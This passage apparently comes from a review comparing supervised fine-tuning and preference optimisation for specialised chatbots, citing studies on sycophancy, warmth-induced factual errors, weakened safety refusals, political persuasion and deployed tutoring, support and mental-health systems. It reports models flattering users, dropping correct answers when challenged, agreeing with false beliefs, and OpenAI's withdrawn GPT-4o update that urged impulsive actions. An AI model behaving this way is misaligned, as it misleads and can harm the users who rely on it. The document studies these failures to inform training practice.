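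Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separates sycophantic answers from others, then measured how strongly each training example pointed that way. SFT and preference examples had broadly similar averages, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. This comparison probably underestimates DPO's effect, because DPO learns from the difference between two replies, not their average content. In all three models' data, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that other models wrote many of the SFT examples and may have picked up sycophancy from their own preference training.

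Part of the disagreement in this literature comes from using "sycophancy" for both shifting an answer towards a claim in the question and dropping an answer because the user objects. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from five lineages. Every base model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the question, and did so more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. Base models mostly kept their answers after a plain "I don't think that's right", while every version with further training changed its answer more often. When the user named an alternative, most of the further-trained versions dropped firmly held answers almost as readily as uncertain ones.

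These models are all general assistants, but builders of specialised models often pair a strong model's replies with a weak one's, as with the tutors for African languages and the clinical summaries in Savage and colleagues' study. It would be a serious failure for a tutor to abandon a correct answer when a pupil objects, and ordinary quality scores might not reveal it. Preference pairs can also reduce sycophancy if they target it directly, as *TD-DPO* found with replies to autistic children.

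### Warmth and factual errors

SFT alone can make a model less reliable. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They trained five models on the rewritten conversations, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o. These were general assistants, but someone building a counselling or companion chatbot might train it in a similar way.

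After two passes through the data, the models made more factual mistakes. The error rate rose by 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and starting rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages.

Users' messages made the effect larger or smaller:

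- When the user expressed sadness, the warm models' error rate was 11.9 points above the original models'.
- When the user stated a false belief, it was 11 points higher.
- When the user expressed admiration for the model, it was only 5.2 points higher.

The warm models were therefore least reliable with the people a counselling chatbot is most likely to serve. In the paper's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects the mistake, while the warm one sympathises and agrees with the false claim.

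As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a *cold* style. These models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than those of the original models, so fine-tuning in itself didn't cause the errors. Shorter replies didn't explain them either, since adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing the original models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

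The rewriting instructions told GPT-4o to preserve accuracy, so it's not obvious why imitating its replies should teach a model to make errors. The researchers suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so training a model to sound warm also brings out the habit of not contradicting people. They propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists.

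They ran no preference stage, so their results don't show whether DPO would repair the damage or add to it. Tsai and Chen's warmest healthcare model, trained with DPO, comforted a patient and then prescribed drugs that could no longer help. This suggests that preference training for warmth carries a similar risk, but it is a single reply, not a measured error rate.

### Lost skills and weaker refusals

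Losses of general skill usually first appear during SFT, mostly in small models or after narrow training. The warm models kept their scores on MMLU and school mathematics, except for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Bhatia and colleagues found no loss on four standard tests after SFT on general conversations. SFT on statistics lowered the mathematics score of StatLLaMA, a specialised model, by 6 to 11 points.

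Preference optimisation doesn't reliably restore skills lost during SFT. DPO recovered about 4 of the lost points in two versions of StatLLaMA, but it lowered the mathematics score of AMALIA, the Portuguese model. Both models' preference pairs included mathematics, so including a lost skill in the pairs doesn't guarantee that DPO will restore it.

Findings on safety refusals come mainly from general assistants, and they are mixed even for SFT alone. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found instead that training for warmth made models easier to trick into harmful replies. The training data may explain the difference, because Ibrahim and colleagues included refusals as one of six equally sampled kinds of conversation. Cheung and Yang reduced the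 problem by rewriting users' messages to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm, calming replies. Developers could use either approach without adding preference optimisation.

Preference training can also weaken the safety that SFT taught. In a separate part of their study, Karouzos and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on a larger model's safe replies to requests about violence. After SFT, an automatic filter passed 99.8% of Olmo's replies to requests about cybercrime and 95.6% of those about violence. DPO then lowered these figures to 74.5% and 63.1%, even though the larger model's safe replies were the chosen responses in the preference pairs. The same training didn't weaken Llama's safety, and neither KTO nor ORPO weakened Olmo's. Likelihood displacement is a plausible cause, since Razin and colleagues saw refusals fall similarly, but Karouzos and colleagues didn't measure it.

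DPO helped when SFT had left the model unsafe. After SFT on ordinary replies from the safety data set, fewer than 45% of Olmo's replies about cybercrime passed the filter. DPO on pairs labelled by people for safety raised this to up to 82.7%. So DPO can add safe behaviour that SFT never taught, but the results don't show whether it can restore refusals that a model lost while learning to be a tutor or counsellor. To test that, a builder would have to measure refusals in the original instruct model, after SFT on domain dialogue, and again after DPO.

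## Evidence from human users and deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from LLM judges, simulated users or experts who read sample replies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how conversations affected the people having them. One of its experiments compared SFT, a reward model and both together, using the same two language models and thousands of people. The models' task was to change political opinions, which few builders of specialised models would want, but there seems to be no comparison of training methods on this scale for medical assistants, tutors or counselling chatbots.

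### The persuasion experiments

The three studies had 76,977 participants, all adults in the UK. Each person rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model for two to ten turns, and rated the same statements again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference in final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

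The comparison of training methods was in the second study, which had 27,605 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues started from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters, and gave both SFT on 100,000 general conversations so that they could chat. They then tested four versions of each:

- One had no further training.
- One had more SFT, on 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study.
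- One used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At every turn the Llama model drafted 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.
- One combined the two, with the SFT model writing the drafts.

About 19,300 people talked to one of these eight models. The table shows how many points each version moved opinions on the 100-point scale.

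| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| General chat training only | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model selects replies | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

Across both models, the reward model added 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75). SFT added 0.26 points (−0.17 to 0.69), so it may have had no effect. There was no sign that either method made the other more or less effective. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

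The comparison is slightly unfair to SFT. The reward model was trained on six times as many conversations, presumably including failures as well as successes. Choosing examples by how far someone's opinion moved also favours people who are easy to persuade, so the SFT examples may have been little better than average.

SFT raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points, while the reward model lowered it by 2.2. The reward model also increased the number of factual claims by about one per conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every factual claim, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

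False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. More likely, accuracy fell because the reward for changing opinions didn't favour true claims over false ones. A health assistant rewarded for getting patients to follow its advice could become less accurate in the same way, so its builder would need to measure accuracy separately.

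The reward model had a much smaller effect on commercial models that already had their developers' full training. It added an average of 0.63 points across versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts are more alike, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A builder who starts from a heavily trained instruct model could see a similarly small gain.

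### Selecting replies and training on pairs

The reward model in these experiments never changed the language model's weights. It only chose among drafts, and this limits what it can do. If a model writes reply $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the chance that $y$ appears anywhere among $n$ drafts is at most $n\,\pi(y)$. Therefore

$$\pi_{\text{selected}}(y) \le n\, \pi(y)$$

Selecting one of 12 drafts can make a reply at most 12 times as likely at that turn, but DPO has no such limit. In outcome A of the earlier headache-patient example, the chosen reply became 55 times as likely, and the rejected one fell to less than a millionth of its former probability.

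Selection also can't cause likelihood displacement, because no gradient lowers the probability of a rejected reply. But the system has to generate and score 12 drafts at every turn, whereas DPO adds no computation after training.

The persuasion result supports part of the case for a second stage, because a model that had learned to judge replies produced a gain that imitating successful conversations did not. It doesn't show that DPO would have added the same 2.3 points. The researchers could have made a preference pair from the best and worst of each set of 12 drafts, much as the AMALIA team did with 32 replies, but they didn't test a model trained this way.

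### Live tests in customer service

The builders of T-Tech's customer-support system tried preference training but left it out. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logs of human operators' actions, such as clicking a control, sending a message or closing a chat (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*). The model then suggested actions to operators, who accepted or corrected them.

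When the team ran DPO on this feedback after SFT, accuracy at predicting operators' actions in recorded sessions fell from 76.0% to 70.0%. The team attributes the drop to an uneven mix of actions in the data and to noisy rejections. In a sample of rejected suggestions, 37% weren't really wrong and had been rejected because of an operator's personal preference or because the step was optional.

The same feedback also improved SFT. Adding 40,000 operator corrections to 170,000 logged steps raised accuracy from 14.9% to 25.7% on the kind of case operators had rejected, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%. This resembles Choudhury and Sodhi's finding that a game-playing agent learned more from imitating corrections than from applying DPO to them. The team also trained a critic on the accept-or-reject decisions. The model acts alone only when the critic predicts that the action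 is likely to be right, so here too a learned judge filters the model's output without changing its weights.

In a live test with about 15,000 customers in each group, operators using the whole system spent 139 seconds of active time per customer, compared with 227 seconds for operators working unaided, with no significant difference in the quality of the outcome. Operators accepted 87% of suggested clicks but only 51% of suggested messages to customers. Tone and wording matter most in the messages, so preference training on messages alone might still have been worthwhile.

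ByteDance used a longer training process for its customer-service model, alternating SFT and reinforcement learning twice (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*). The table shows scores on the company's own benchmark for the version built on a proprietary model.

| Stage | Overall score (of 100) | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
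| Starting model | 67.0 | 23.7% |
| SFT | 71.1 | 43.9% |
| First reinforcement learning | 79.7 | 38.1% |
| New SFT on selected outputs | 74.2 | 38.6% |
| Second reinforcement learning | 83.6 | 19.7% |

SFT nearly doubled the hallucination rate, and the rate fell below its starting level only after a stage that penalised hallucinations directly. The team used the proprietary model it was training to judge dialogue quality, so the overall scores may be inflated.

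The team then ran a live test on 65% of traffic in two services. Compared with the existing production model, the finished model resolved 23.67% more issues on average and transferred 6.6% fewer customers to human staff. Because the test compared only these two models, it can't show how much of the improvement came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning.

### A live test of DPO in a mental-health chatbot

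The closest evidence to a live test of preference optimisation comes from Slingshot AI, which makes a mental-health chatbot called Ash. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) reports an A/B test, in which different users of the same product get different versions. The company had used DPO on synthetic data to reduce faults, such as unempathetic replies, in three chatbot models. The table shows the percentage of chatbot messages with a fault before and after DPO.

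| Chatbot model | With simulated users | With real users |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-based | 2.65 → 3.25 | 2.71 → 3.56 |
| Llama-based | 2.42 → 2.87 | 2.32 → 2.64 |
| GPT-based | 1.78 → 2.13 | 1.54 → 1.42 |

With real users, DPO did not clearly lower the fault rate of any of the three models. The Qwen-based model's rate rose by almost a third, and the changes in the other two were small enough to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues write that simulated and real users showed the same trend for all three models, but the GPT-based model's rate rose with simulated users and fell slightly with real ones.

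The published test statistics imply roughly 9,000 messages for each version. Messages from one user are likely to resemble each other, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than 9,000 independent messages would provide. GPT-5 counted the faults, and a person who checked 100 sessions agreed with only 45% of those it had flagged. Zhu and colleagues don't say how they trained the models before DPO, so this may not be a clean comparison of SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO. The study does show that DPO aimed at a specific fault can make a product worse for its users.

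DPO did better on the paper's main task, building the simulated users. The researchers first used SFT on up to 160,000 real sessions to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write the *user's* messages. They then trained a classifier to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, and used DPO to favour messages that it classified as real.

Four members of the team compared real and simulated sessions side by side. They identified the real one 67% of the time when the simulator had been trained with SFT alone and 55% of the time after three rounds of DPO, where guessing would give 50%. Each figure covers only 100 pairs, so chance could explain the drop. But across 14 chatbots, the correlation between fault rates with simulated users and with real users also rose, from 0.53 after SFT to 0.78 after the third round of DPO.

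DPO also made the simulated users' wording more varied, although it usually makes replies more alike. Repetition probably helped identify sessions as simulated, so the preference pairs rewarded variety.

### Google's tutoring models

*LearnLM* (Modi, Veerubhotla and colleagues, 2024) describes in general terms how Google trained its tutor. The team added teaching examples to Gemini's post-training data, with instructions describing how the tutor should teach. Education experts preferred the resulting model to the Gemini model it started from. That comparison tests all the added training at once, so it doesn't show what each stage contributed. The experts also judged the teaching rather than learning from it themselves.

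Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a later trial that measured learning itself, among 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The other classes had their usual lessons. An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests.

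Pupils in the Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or about twice the estimate. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

This is far better evidence that a product helps learners than any LLM judge's score, but the Gemini classes differed from the others in many ways:

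- Pupils worked in pairs on tablets or computers.
- Teachers set goals and wrote opening prompts for each session, then led a class discussion.
- Gemini itself, with all its training, took part in the lesson.

The researchers gave both groups of teachers the same training, so a difference in training can't explain the result. They also write that the intervention "is not a technological fix" and call the teachers' contribution essential.

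Even Gemini's share of the gain can't be attributed to a single training stage or a single model. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro during the trial, so pupils used the older model for about six weeks and the newer one for three. In the transcripts, 76% of Gemini's messages contained guiding questions and only 2% contained direct solutions. This pattern could have come from preference training, SFT or the instructions in the product's prompt.

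### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days. GPT-4o is a general assistant, but the failure matters to anyone who plans to train a model on users' ratings. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains such updates with SFT on ideal replies, then reinforcement learning on several reward signals. For this update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

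OpenAI says the new model, as well as complimenting users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished the release on 25 April, changed the model's instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so the new reward based on them probably made the problem worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It hasn't published a comparison that removes one change at a time, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Laboratory measurements of open models suggest that SFT can also produce a good deal of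 sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The A/B test also looked good, because users liked the new model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. It has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release and let concerns about behaviour block a release.

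A thumbs-up records whether a user liked a reply at the time, not whether the advice turned out well. The A/B test was very unlikely to reveal the fault because, like the reward, it relied heavily on users' approval. Counselling chatbots are especially prone to this problem because a distressed person may well prefer a reply that agrees with them.

### How few direct comparisons exist

There are hardly any published comparisons in which real users of a specialised chatbot got either an SFT-only version or a version trained with both stages. The Ash test comes closest, but it is unclear how its control models were trained.

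Cost explains part of the gap, at least where outcomes are slow to appear. If preference training accounted for 0.1 standard deviations of a tutor's benefit, that would be well over a third of the whole effect in the Sierra Leone trial. Based on the uncertainty in that trial, a study would need roughly 500 classes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Faults in a chatbot's messages are much easier to study. Detecting a fall in the fault rate from 2.7% to 2.2% would take about 15,000 messages for each version, or more if many come from the same user's conversations. The SFT-only model usually exists already, so a company with a busy chatbot could run this test with little extra training. It would still need people to check the fault counts, and a measure of harm that doesn't depend on whether users liked the reply.
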